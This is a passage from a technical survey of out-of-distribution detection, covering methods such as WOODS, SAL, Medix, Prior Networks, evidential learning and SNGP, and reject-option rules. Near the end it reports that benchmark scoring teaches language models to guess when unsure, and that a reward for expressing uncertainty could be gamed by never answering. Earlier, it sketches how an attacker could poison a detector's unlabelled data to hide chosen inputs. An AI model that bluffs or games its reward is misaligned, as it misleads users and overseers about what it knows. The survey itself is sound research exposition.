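- The classification loss on the labelled ID inputs is at most a fixed value.

Without the first limit, the best solution would be to flag everything.

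A joint objective with a fixed weight λ could fail in this way. Suppose the detection loss is the share of ID inputs flagged plus λ times the share of wild inputs accepted. Where only ID inputs occur, accepting them adds λ(1 − π) times as much to the loss as flagging them. With λ = 1.2, the ideal detector accepts these inputs if π is 0.5, since 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1, but flags them all if π is 0.1, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Requiring that at most 5% of ID inputs be flagged prevents this for any value of π.

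To make the problem suitable for gradient descent, Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the count of detection errors with a sigmoid of the energy score. They enforce the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on each limit during training. If u is the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit, the weight on that loss is

max(0, v + βu)

The multiplier v rises after each pass through the data if the loss is above its limit, and β rises if the loss exceeds that limit by more than a set tolerance. The weight can fall to zero once the loss is far enough below the limit.

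The developer still has to tune the two limits and the speed at which the weights grow. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known OOD examples for validation, which a developer with only wild data would not have.

They also prove, for two classes, that the detection loss on P_out approaches the best achievable value as the sample sizes grow, with an error proportional to 1/π. The proof requires a limit on the network's flexibility. They acknowledge that deep networks can fit even random labels, and rely on pre-training, weight decay and a low learning rate to limit that flexibility.

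In the main test on CIFAR-100, 10% of the wild data was OOD (π = 0.1), and these images came from the same collection as the OOD test images. Averaged over five collections, the FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS, 7.8% for a variant with a binary head, and 18.9% for Outlier Exposure, which was trained on the same wild data as if all of it were OOD. Accuracy was 74.8% for WOODS, 75.2% for the variant and 71.7% for Outlier Exposure, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary classifier.

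### Lowering confidence on the whole unlabelled set

Outlier Exposure did surprisingly well in that test, even though 90% of its "outliers" were ID images. Its FPR95 was far below the 79.9% of the ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar et al., 2023) explains why this can work. Its method fine-tunes a classifier with the same loss as Outlier Exposure and deliberately treats every unlabelled input as an outlier.

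ID inputs occur in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, so the two terms of the loss pull their predictions in opposite directions. OOD inputs occur only in the unlabelled set, where nothing opposes the uniform target. With π = 0.1 and the paper's usual λ of 0.5, the uniform target has a weight of 0.45 on ID inputs and the correct label has a weight of 1. For an unambiguous image and ten classes, the ideal probability of the correct class is

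(1 + 0.45/10) / 1.45 = 72%

The classifier gives every class a probability of 10% for an out-of-distribution image. It is less confident about in-distribution images than it should be, but a threshold on its confidence can still separate the two groups.

Choi and colleagues prove a version of this result, assuming that the training loss is close to its minimum, the labels are free of noise, and the network's output changes smoothly with its input. They also assume that the ID and OOD examples in the unlabelled set have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The guarantee covers only test inputs in those neighbourhoods, so it does not extend to new kinds of OOD input. Smoothness matters because the labelled and unlabelled sets contain different ID images. A network that memorised them could be confident about the labelled images and uncertain about the unlabelled ones, so the two terms would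 not cancel.

They report that their method lowered FPR95 by 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on CIFAR-100 compared with Outlier Exposure. Most of the advantage may come from the data, since their unlabelled set contained examples from the test distribution while the outliers for Outlier Exposure came from elsewhere. In the WOODS experiment, where both methods used the same wild data, the uniform loss did worse than the constrained objective.

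### SAL: filter first, then train

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to identify the outliers before training on them. Their method, Separate And Learn (SAL), has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. Compute the average gradient of its loss over those data, as a reference.
3. For each wild input, treat the predicted class as the label, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the penultimate layer, and subtract the reference.
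4. Stack these gradients in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find its top singular vector v. This is the direction along which the squared lengths of the gradients' projections have the largest sum.
5. Score each wild input by its squared projection on v. Keep those that score above a threshold T, chosen so that about 95% of labelled ID inputs score below it.
6. Train a binary head to separate the labelled ID data from these candidate outliers, together with the classification loss.

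For example, suppose three wild inputs have gradients (0.1, −0.2), (−0.2, 0.1) and (2, 1) after step 3. The top singular vector is about (0.90, 0.44), and the scores are 0.00, 0.02 and 5.00, so the third input is the obvious candidate outlier.

The filter works only if OOD inputs have unusual gradients, and those that the classifier labels very confidently do not. With the predicted class as the label, the slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is that class's probability minus 1. For the helicopter's logits of 5, 2 and 1, the slope is −0.064. Doubling the logits shrinks it to −0.003, and the gradients for all the weights shrink too. The filter can therefore miss the OOD inputs about which the classifier is most overconfident.

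In the same CIFAR-100 test as WOODS, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the WOODS variant with a binary head. SAL's accuracy was lower, at 73.7% against 75.2%. Both parts of the method helped reduce FPR95. Using the filter score directly as a detector, without the binary head, raised it to 33.6%, and assigning random labels to the wild inputs in step 3 raised it to 57.4%.

### The error bounds for SAL

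Du and colleagues bound two filtering errors: the share of wild ID inputs above the threshold, ERR_in, and the share of wild OOD inputs below it, ERR_out. With a probability of at least 90%,

ERR_in ≤ 8β₁R*/T + sampling terms

ERR_out ≤ max(0, 1 − Δ/π) / (1 − T/M′) + sampling terms

R* is the lowest achievable classification risk on ID data, β₁ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, and M′ is the largest possible filter score. Δ grows with the discrepancy ζ, a lower limit on the distance between the average gradients of ID and wild data. A further theorem bounds how much worse the final detector is than the best one available. This gap is small when both filtering errors are small, but the theorem covers only OOD inputs from the same distribution, P_out, as those in the wild data.

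The bounds assume a smooth loss, bounded weights and a discrepancy of at least ζ for every classifier with low ID risk. If R* is close to zero, the main term of ERR_out vanishes when ζ is at least 1.011√π. Du and colleagues found that this condition held for CIFAR-100 with texture images at values of π from 0.05 to 1.

The condition gets harder to meet as π falls, although it appears to get easier. Only the OOD part of the wild data contributes to the discrepancy, which is therefore π times the distance between the average ID and OOD gradients. That distance must be at least 1.011/√π, which is 1.4 for π = 0.5 and 10.1 for π = 0.01.

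The sampling terms are a more serious problem for deep networks. They grow with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled images. The network in the experiments has about 2.2 million weights and used 25,000 labelled images, so √(d/n) is about 9 even before the constants. An upper bound on an error rate is useless if it is above 1, so the theorem explains when the filter should work but gives no useful guarantee for the detector in the experiments.

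With texture images as the wild OOD data and π = 0.05, the filter missed 37% of the OOD inputs and wrongly selected 3.1% of the ID inputs. Because ID inputs were 19 times as common, they made up almost half of the inputs selected. The final detector still had an FPR95 of 5.8%, almost the same as the 5.6% at π = 0.5. A binary head can evidently tolerate many ID inputs mislabelled as outliers, probably because the correctly labelled ID data outweigh them.

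### When the test data differ from the wild data

In the main experiments, about 70% of most OOD collections went into the wild data and the rest into the test set. The detectors therefore had to recognise more images from a collection they had already trained on. Both papers also report a harder test with CIFAR-10, in which the wild OOD data were a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. The average FPR95s over the same five test collections, in per cent, were:

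| Method | Wild OOD data from the test collection | Wild OOD data from Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| Energy loss | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 |

SAL's FPR95 is about ten times as high in the second column, and its lead over WOODS shrinks from 3.1 to 2.1 percentage points. WOODS has a slightly higher average AUROC, at 97.9% against 97.5%. All four methods still do better than the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which has an FPR95 of 32.9%.

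The results for CIFAR-100 are less encouraging. With Tiny Images as the wild OOD data, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 54.3%. Du and colleagues report 42.8% on the same five collections for ASH, a post-hoc method that prunes the network's activations and needs no wild data. Even a change in image preparation can matter. SAL had an FPR95 of 43.1% when it was trained on cropped images from Tiny ImageNet and tested on resized ones.

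### Medix: a median instead of a dominant direction

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's two stages but changes the filter. It takes the median of the wild gradients separately in each coordinate. If most wild inputs are ID, this median should be close to the reference gradient, and OOD inputs pull it away. The algorithm repeatedly removes the inputs whose individual removal would bring the median closest to the reference, and stops when the improvement becomes small. The removed inputs become the training outliers.

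The theory covers an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs in the wild data. Apart from sampling terms, it bounds the share of ID inputs wrongly removed by π/(1 − π). Even a filter that chose at random would satisfy this bound, because it would remove only as many inputs as there are OOD inputs. The bound on the share of OOD inputs kept includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is 4.5 at π = 0.1 and falls below 1 only when π exceeds one third. Abbas and colleagues state that the theorems do not cover the step-by-step algorithm they use.

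At π = 0.5, Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.7% for WOODS. The paper says that Medix outperforms all the baselines, but its main tables leave out SAL. Du and colleagues report an average of 1.4% for SAL on the same five collections and at the same π. The WOODS figures in the two papers are identical, so the comparison is probably fair.

### HaloScope: from unfamiliar images to false statements

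*HaloScope* (2024) applies the two-stage idea to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that a language model produces. The wild data are the model's own unlabelled answers, some true and some false. The method factorises the matrix of the model's internal representations of these answers to estimate which are hallucinated, then trains a binary classifier on those estimates. Du presents SAL and HaloScope as parts of one research programme, and their mathematics is similar.

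The analogy with OOD detection is loose because a false answer can look familiar. A sentence that gives the wrong year for a famous battle may differ from the correct one by a single digit, while a true answer about an obscure topic may look much more unusual. Whether an answer is true depends on the world as well as the text, so no distribution of text can define truth.

SAL also has labelled ID data, which provide a reference for normal gradients. HaloScope estimates membership from the unlabelled mixture without such a reference, so it needs another basis for deciding which group contains the false answers. On hard questions, false answers may even be the majority. The mixture also changes whenever developers update the model or users ask different questions. *HaloScope* leaves shifts between the unlabelled data and the test data to future work.

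### Rare outliers, drift and deliberate contamination

The smallest OOD share in the WOODS and SAL experiments was 5%, and many deployed systems may receive far fewer OOD inputs. If SAL's filtering error rates stayed the same at π = 0.01, about 83% of its candidates would be ID inputs. The filter may also become less accurate. In the example with three gradients, replacing each of the two small ones with 500 copies turns the top singular vector towards the scatter of the ID inputs. The outlier's score drops from 5.00 to 0.63, although it is still the highest.

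Drift in the ID data can cause a different error. If a replacement camera makes every picture slightly darker, the wild data differ from the training data even when π is zero. All these methods may then learn to flag dark pictures of known classes. Labelled images from the new camera would correct this, but collecting them removes part of the advantage of using unlabelled data.

Anyone who can send inputs to a deployed system can influence its wild data. An attacker might submit thousands of pictures of horses to a system that classifies CIFAR-10 images, so that horses are more common in the wild data than in the training data. WOODS could then reduce its loss by flagging horses. Its 5% limit on flagged ID inputs applies to the average over all classes, and horses are a tenth of the ID data, so the detector could flag half of the ID horses without exceeding the limit.

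An attacker could also hide OOD inputs from SAL's filter. Suppose the inputs to be hidden have the gradient (2, 1). If the attacker added enough inputs with the gradient (−3, 6), the top singular vector would become perpendicular to (2, 1), so the hidden inputs would score close to zero and never become training outliers. Using several singular vectors might help, but in Du and colleagues' test without an attacker, going from one vector to six raised the FPR95 from 5.7% to 7.8%. Medix uses a median, which limits the effect of a few extreme gradients, but this fails once the attacker supplies more than half of the wild data.

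## Modelling distributional uncertainty directly

In the one-euro coin example, the ideal softmax output is the same for a coin's common side and a poker chip, although the two inputs call for different responses. More photographs of common sides would not make them easier to classify, but labelled photographs of poker chips would let the developer add a class for them.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate three sources of uncertainty:

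- Data uncertainty arises because classes overlap or labels are noisy. More training data do not reduce it.
- Model uncertainty arises because a limited training set does not determine the right weights. It shrinks as the training set grows.
- Distributional uncertainty arises because an input comes from a distribution other than the training one.

Many writers call data uncertainty "aleatoric" and use "epistemic" for any uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which covers the other two. Malinin and Gales give each source its own factor in the prediction:

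p(k | x, D) = ∬ p(k | μ) · p(μ | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dμ dθ

Here D is the training data, θ the network's weights and μ a list of K class probabilities. The factors represent data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order.

Older methods leave out the middle factor and use model uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. All three produce several predictions for an input, and the mutual information measures how much they disagree. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

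Suppose three networks each give car, bus and truck a probability of 1/3. The entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both log 3, or 1.099 nats, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is 0. If instead each network is certain of a different class, the average prediction is still 1/3 for each class, but the individual entropies are 0, so the mutual information is 1.099 nats.

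Measuring the spread of predictions requires several networks or several runs, and nothing forces the predictions to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales therefore train a single network, called a Prior Network, to output the spread directly.

### A distribution over class probabilities

A Prior Network usually outputs the K parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities:

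Dir(μ | α) ∝ Πₖ μₖ^(αₖ − 1), with every αₖ > 0

The average prediction for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. Malinin and Gales call α₀ the precision, because the distribution becomes narrower as it grows. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) give the same average prediction but very different spreads:

| Parameters | Average prediction for each class | Standard deviation | Mutual information (nats) |
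|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 1/3 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

With (1, 1, 1), every list of class probabilities is equally likely, which suits the poker chip. With (100, 100, 100), the class probabilities are almost certainly close to 1/3 each, which suits the common side of a coin. The formula for the mutual information is

I = Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1) − log(αₖ/α₀)]

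where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. In both rows the entropy of the average prediction is log 3, or 1.099. For (1, 1, 1) the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, which leaves 0.265. For (100, 100, 100) it is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.095, which leaves 0.003.

An ordinary classifier's logits zₖ define a Dirichlet distribution if we set its parameters to αₖ = exp(zₖ). The mean of this distribution is the softmax output, and the logarithm of its precision, Σₖ αₖ, is the negative energy. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the precision but not the cross-entropy, so a Prior Network must be trained with a loss that also determines the precision.

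### Training on sharp and flat targets

Malinin and Gales use the joint objective with a Dirichlet distribution as the target for each input:

E_ID[KL(Dir(α̂) ‖ p(μ | x, θ))] + E_OOD[KL(Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ p(μ | x, θ))]

For an ID input, the target Dir(α̂) is narrow and close to certainty about the correct class. For a training outlier it is flat. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the outliers were CIFAR-100 images, and Malinin and Gales added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

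| Method and score | House numbers | LSUN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| Prior Network, maximum softmax probability | 98.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

The differential entropy in the last row measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution and is highest when the distribution is flat. Using it instead of the maximum softmax probability improves the same network's result by at most 0.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on outliers, which the other two methods did not use. The Prior Network's classification error was 8.5%, compared with 8.0% for the others.

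CIFAR-10's classes hardly overlap, so these tests reveal little about whether a method can distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. To create ambiguity, Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as the OOD data. The AUROC of an ordinary classifier's entropy fell from 98.8% without noise to 58.4%, while the Prior Network's differential entropy still reached 99.8%. But the Prior Network's mutual information, which is supposed to measure distributional uncertainty, had an AUROC of 22.3%, far worse than guessing.

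### Why reverse KL replaced forward KL

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) offers a likely explanation for that failure. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the first version used the forward direction, KL(target ‖ prediction), which is large wherever the target has probability and the prediction has almost none. The prediction must therefore assign probability everywhere the target does.

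Suppose an image is equally likely to show a car, a bus or a truck, and the target adds 100 to the labelled class's parameter. The target is then (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) or (1, 1, 101), each a third of the time. The network receives the same image each time, so it has to fit a mixture with a peak at each class. The Dirichlet distribution with the lowest forward KL has parameters of about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Parameters below 1 push the probability towards the corners, where one class is nearly certain. The mutual information of this distribution is about 0.66 nats, compared with 0.265 for the flat target used for outliers, so by this measure the ambiguous image looks more unfamiliar than an outlier. Differential entropy is highest for the flat distribution, so by that measure the outlier still looks more unfamiliar.

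Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(prediction ‖ target), instead averages the parameters of the three targets, giving (34.3, 34.3, 34.3). This distribution is narrow and centred on 1/3 for each class, and its mutual information is about 0.01 nats. The model now correctly treats the ambiguous image as familiar but hard to classify.

Reverse KL also improved accuracy. Without an auxiliary cross-entropy loss, forward KL gave a classification error of 14.7% on CIFAR-10. Reverse KL gave 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary classifier and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. With mutual information as the score, the AUROCs in per cent were:

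| ID data | OOD data | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

In the last row, the CIFAR-100 network, trained with Tiny ImageNet as its outliers, was little better than guessing on CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble, which needed no outliers, did much better. Malinin and Gales attribute this result to the classifier's accuracy and the choice of outliers rather than the loss. The network's perfect score on LSUN and near-random score on CIFAR-10 do suggest that it had learned something specific to its outliers rather than unfamiliarity in general.

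Because the average prediction and the precision are separate, a target can also combine the correct class with a low precision. Malinin and Gales used targets such as (2, 1, 1) for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to change the prediction. An attacker who knows about this defence has to both change the predicted class and keep the uncertainty low. On CIFAR-10, this took far more computation than attacking the other defences they tested.

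### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning also uses a Dirichlet output but usually trains without outliers. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to subjective logic, a theory of reasoning with degrees of belief. The parameters act as counts of evidence, with (1, 1, 1) meaning no evidence for any of three classes. The loss for an input with label y is

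E[‖μ − e_y‖²] + λ · KL(p(μ | x) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where e_y assigns probability 1 to the correct class, the expectation is over the Dirichlet distribution, and λ is here the weight on the second term. The squared error favours a narrow distribution around the correct class, and the KL term pulls the output back towards the flat one. The hope is that the network collects evidence where it has labelled examples and stays close to flat elsewhere.

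But both terms apply only to training inputs, so the loss leaves the output for a helicopter as undetermined as ERM does. Posterior Networks, a later variant, address this through the form of the output:

αₖ = 1 + N · p(k) · p(h | k)

N is the number of training examples, p(k) is the share that belong to class k, and p(h | k) is the estimated density of that class at the input's features h. If the features lie far from all the training features, the density is close to zero and the Dirichlet distribution is nearly flat. The method works only as well as the density estimate, which is hard to get right when there are many features.

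### What the learned uncertainty means

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, doubt that any such loss can train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty. In their coin-tossing example, each toss is a sample from the coin's true probability of heads, so the tosses can correct a wrong estimate of that probability. But the true probability is a single fixed number, so there are no samples of the correct uncertainty about it, and the data provide no target for the width of the Dirichlet distribution.

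Without the KL term, the average squared error is 0.5 + 0.5/(α₀ + 1) if half the tosses are heads and the two parameters are equal. This is 0.667 for (1, 1) and 0.524 for (10, 10), and it keeps falling as the precision grows. The error is therefore lowest when the model outputs complete certainty that the coin is fair, whether after ten tosses or ten thousand. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

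The KL term prevents this, but then λ helps to determine the reported uncertainty. In a simulation with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the entropy of the best distribution on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to 9.97, for a flat distribution. It was 6.53 after 100 tosses with λ = 0.1, and also 6.53 after 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. (The entropy did fall as the tosses accumulated, apparently because the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole sample. Evidential networks pay it on every training example.)

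Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the ideal output for the penalty per example. They first show that several losses in this literature, including the ID part of the reverse-KL Prior Network, are the same loss under different names. With cross-entropy in place of the squared error, its ideal solution is

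αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ

With λ = 0.01 and three classes, the parameters are (101, 1, 1) for an image that is clearly a car and (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) for one that is equally likely to be any of the three. The precision is 103 in both cases, regardless of how many examples the network has trained on. When Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose but the mutual information barely changed, even though model uncertainty should have shrunk.

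The estimate of data uncertainty also depends on λ. For the evenly ambiguous image, the correct value is log 3, or 1.099 nats, but the ideal network's estimate is 1.089 nats at λ = 0.01 and 0.888 nats at λ = 1.

Shen and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier critique. Two of its proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0, but it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, one of the two theorems fails, while the other holds in a stronger form because the ideal solution above does not narrow to a single point for any positive λ.

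The critics offer different standards for what the uncertainty should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose retraining an ordinary network on many fresh training sets and measuring how much its predictions vary. They did this 100 times on a simple problem with one input and two classes. Evidential networks trained without a regulariser were almost certain everywhere. Adding a regulariser widened their intervals, but these still differed substantially from the variation between retrained networks, especially where there were no data. Changing the regulariser's weight, λ, did not remove the difference. Their theorem for the regularised case shows only that a mismatch exists for some λ and some input, which is a weaker result than the experiment's.

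### Why it can still detect unfamiliar inputs

A detector only needs to rank inputs, which Jürgens and colleagues suggest is why evidential methods do well on OOD data. A precision of 103 on every ID input is a poor measure of how much the network has learned about each one, but it is convenient for detection as long as the precision is lower on OOD inputs.

Shen and colleagues interpret these methods as energy-based detectors. The logarithm of the precision is the negative energy, so training towards a precision of about 1/λ on ID data and K on outliers closely resembles using the energy loss with two margins. With λ = 0.01 and three classes, the margins would be about −4.6 and −1.1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, smaller values of λ, which widen the gap between the margins, generally gave better detection. Neither training on outliers nor a density model brought a clear advantage, which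 is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Malinin and Gales reported.

The criticism matters more when someone uses the number itself, for example to decide whether a medical classifier has enough training data. Shen and colleagues' answer is to keep the Dirichlet output but give it a target with a statistical meaning:

1. Train several networks, each on a different random subset of the training data.
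2. Record all their predictions for each training input.
3. Train one network whose Dirichlet distribution fits those predictions.

The third step, distillation, uses forward KL. The earlier argument against forward KL does not apply here, because Malinin and Gales objected to it only when the data are class labels. In distillation, the data are lists of class probabilities, which are samples from the distribution the network has to learn.

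Bengs and colleagues argued in 2023 that virtually no loss of a certain kind could reward correct second-order predictions. Shen and colleagues reply that this result covers losses computed from labels and does not apply to distillation, where the target distribution is available. In their comparison, distilled networks detected OOD inputs better than the usual evidential networks, particularly on CIFAR-100. However, the developer must first train all the networks being distilled, and the method assumes that those networks agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones.

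### Do networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Recent evidence on Bayesian networks is mixed. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained Bayesian and ordinary networks on 5,000 images and drew 500 sets of weights for each Bayesian prediction. On handwritten digits, the Bayesian networks' mutual information had AUROCs of 93% to 99.5% on four OOD collections, compared with 72% to 84% for the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output.

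On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the order reversed:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 90.8 | 82.7 | 92.5 | 95.9 |
| Bayesian network, entropy of the average | 91.1 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 96.9 |
| Bayesian network, mutual information | 79.0 | 78.4 | 60.8 | 56.4 |

Averaging over many sets of weights helped slightly. The score designed to isolate disagreement between the sampled networks did much worse than plain entropy, and on textures it was not far above chance. This may be partly because Raina and Schmah's prior kept the weights close to their pre-trained values, which would limit how much the networks' predictions could differ. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on digits with Monte Carlo dropout still gives some pictures of clothing a very low entropy.

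### Distance from the training data

Averaging an ensemble also does not remove errors that all its members share, such as overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) instead changes a single network so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

They begin by asking what a classifier should predict when it knows nothing about an input. Suppose that the classifier chooses its probabilities first and an opponent then chooses the true class to make the loss as large as possible. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true class, the loss when the true class is k is

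1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

The opponent picks the class with the lowest probability. The worst loss for the helicopter's softmax output of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 is 1.84. A uniform prediction has a loss of 2/3 whichever class the opponent picks.

The uniform prediction has a lower worst-case loss than any other. For any prediction, the worst loss is at least as large as the average over all K classes, which is 1 − 2/K + Σⱼ pⱼ². The sum of squares is smallest, at 1/K, only when all the probabilities are equal, so the worst loss is at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction achieves this. Liu, Padhy and colleagues prove the result for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

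For an input that may or may not be ID, the best prediction is a mixture of the ID class probabilities and the uniform prediction, weighted by how likely the input is to be ID. Training on outliers with uniform targets has the same ideal solution, because it averages the training targets. The derivation here instead guards against the worst case and uses no outliers.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues note that the argument makes strong assumptions, treating the OOD data as adversarial and the classes as entirely distinct. If a classifier trained on ordinary trucks receives a pickup truck, a prediction that leans towards "truck" may be more sensible than a uniform one. The argument also assumes that every OOD input belongs to one of the K classes, although a helicopter belongs to none of them. A uniform prediction is also what the classifier should give for an ambiguous ID input, so a detector needs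 some further measure of unfamiliarity to distinguish the two cases.

Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), gets this measure from distance to the training data. In an ordinary network, confidence depends on how far the features are from the decision boundary, not from the training data. SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean. With a single training example whose output is known, the variance at distance d from it would be 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

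An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets because its computation time grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP approximates it by passing the features through fixed random weights and a cosine, then learning a linear layer on top. A single pass through the network gives both the prediction and its variance.

The variance is useful only if unfamiliar inputs also have unfamiliar features. SNGP therefore limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances. It uses spectral normalisation, which caps how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most a, with a below 1, then L blocks multiply the distance between two inputs by a factor between (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L. For ten blocks and a = 0.1, these limits are 0.35 and 2.6. For a = 0.5 they are 0.001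 and 58, so two different inputs could still end up with almost the same features. Stricter limits make the network less flexible, and most networks reduce the number of dimensions, so SNGP preserves distances only approximately.

Both changes were necessary in a test with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. With the Gaussian process alone, the network still placed OOD points close to ID ones in feature space and was confident about them. With spectral normalisation alone, the ordinary final layer remained confident far from the data. On larger image and language tasks, Liu, Padhy and colleagues report that SNGP detected OOD inputs better than other single-network methods, and that using an ensemble of SNGP networks improved the results further.

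SNGP can be trained without outliers, but it needs a suitable distance between inputs. The theory assumes a distance that reflects meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in content. Spectral normalisation can preserve only the distance between inputs as the network receives them. For images, this is a distance between pixel values, which, as with RBF networks, does not show whether an image belongs to a new class.

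## When to predict and when to abstain

A deployed system has to decide whether to return a class. It should abstain on unfamiliar inputs and on familiar ones that it would probably get wrong. Cheng and colleagues note that early work on pattern recognition treated these as separate tasks, called distance rejection and ambiguity rejection respectively. Ambiguity rejection is simpler because it requires no assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

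### Chow's rule

Suppose that every input is ID, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If M(x) is again the probability of the most likely class, predicting that class costs 1 − M(x) on average. The system should therefore abstain when

1 − M(x) > c

This is Chow's rule, which Chow analysed in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. No other rule has a lower expected loss. With c = 0.3, the system answers only if the most likely class has a probability of at least 70%.

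The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose an object is a traffic sign with probability 90% and a pedestrian with probability 10%. Mistaking a pedestrian for a sign has a loss of 5, and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.5 for predicting "sign" and 0.9 for predicting "pedestrian". If abstaining has a loss of 0.3, the system should abstain even though it is 90% sure the object is a sign. The lowest expected loss of any prediction, here 0.5, is the conditional risk r(x). If every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is 1 − M(x).

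Chow's rule relies on correct class probabilities. If a network assigns 90% confidence to a group of inputs but classifies only 60% of them correctly, it will answer all of them at c = 0.3, although it should abstain. Developers can avoid relying on the exact probabilities by abstaining on a fixed share of inputs, such as the least confident 10%. Only the ranking of the inputs by confidence then matters. Researchers call this selective classification.

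If a scoring system gives no points for either a wrong answer or abstaining, the two are equally bad, so c is 1. A model should then never abstain, because 1 − M(x) can't exceed 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks for language models use this kind of scoring, and that optimising for them teaches models to guess. A model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that expresses uncertainty, because some of its guesses are right. When they asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Penalising errors can make abstaining the better choice. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. *Train for Truth* (2025) instead trained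 a model with the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. However, a model could maximise this reward by never answering.

### A rule for both kinds of error

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to deployments in which a share π of the inputs is OOD. Let q be the probability that the input x is OOD, and let b be the cost of predicting a class for an OOD input. Abstaining on an OOD input is correct and costs nothing. Predicting therefore costs (1 − q)·r(x) + q·b on average, and abstaining costs (1 − q)·c. Dividing both by 1 − q shows that the system should abstain when

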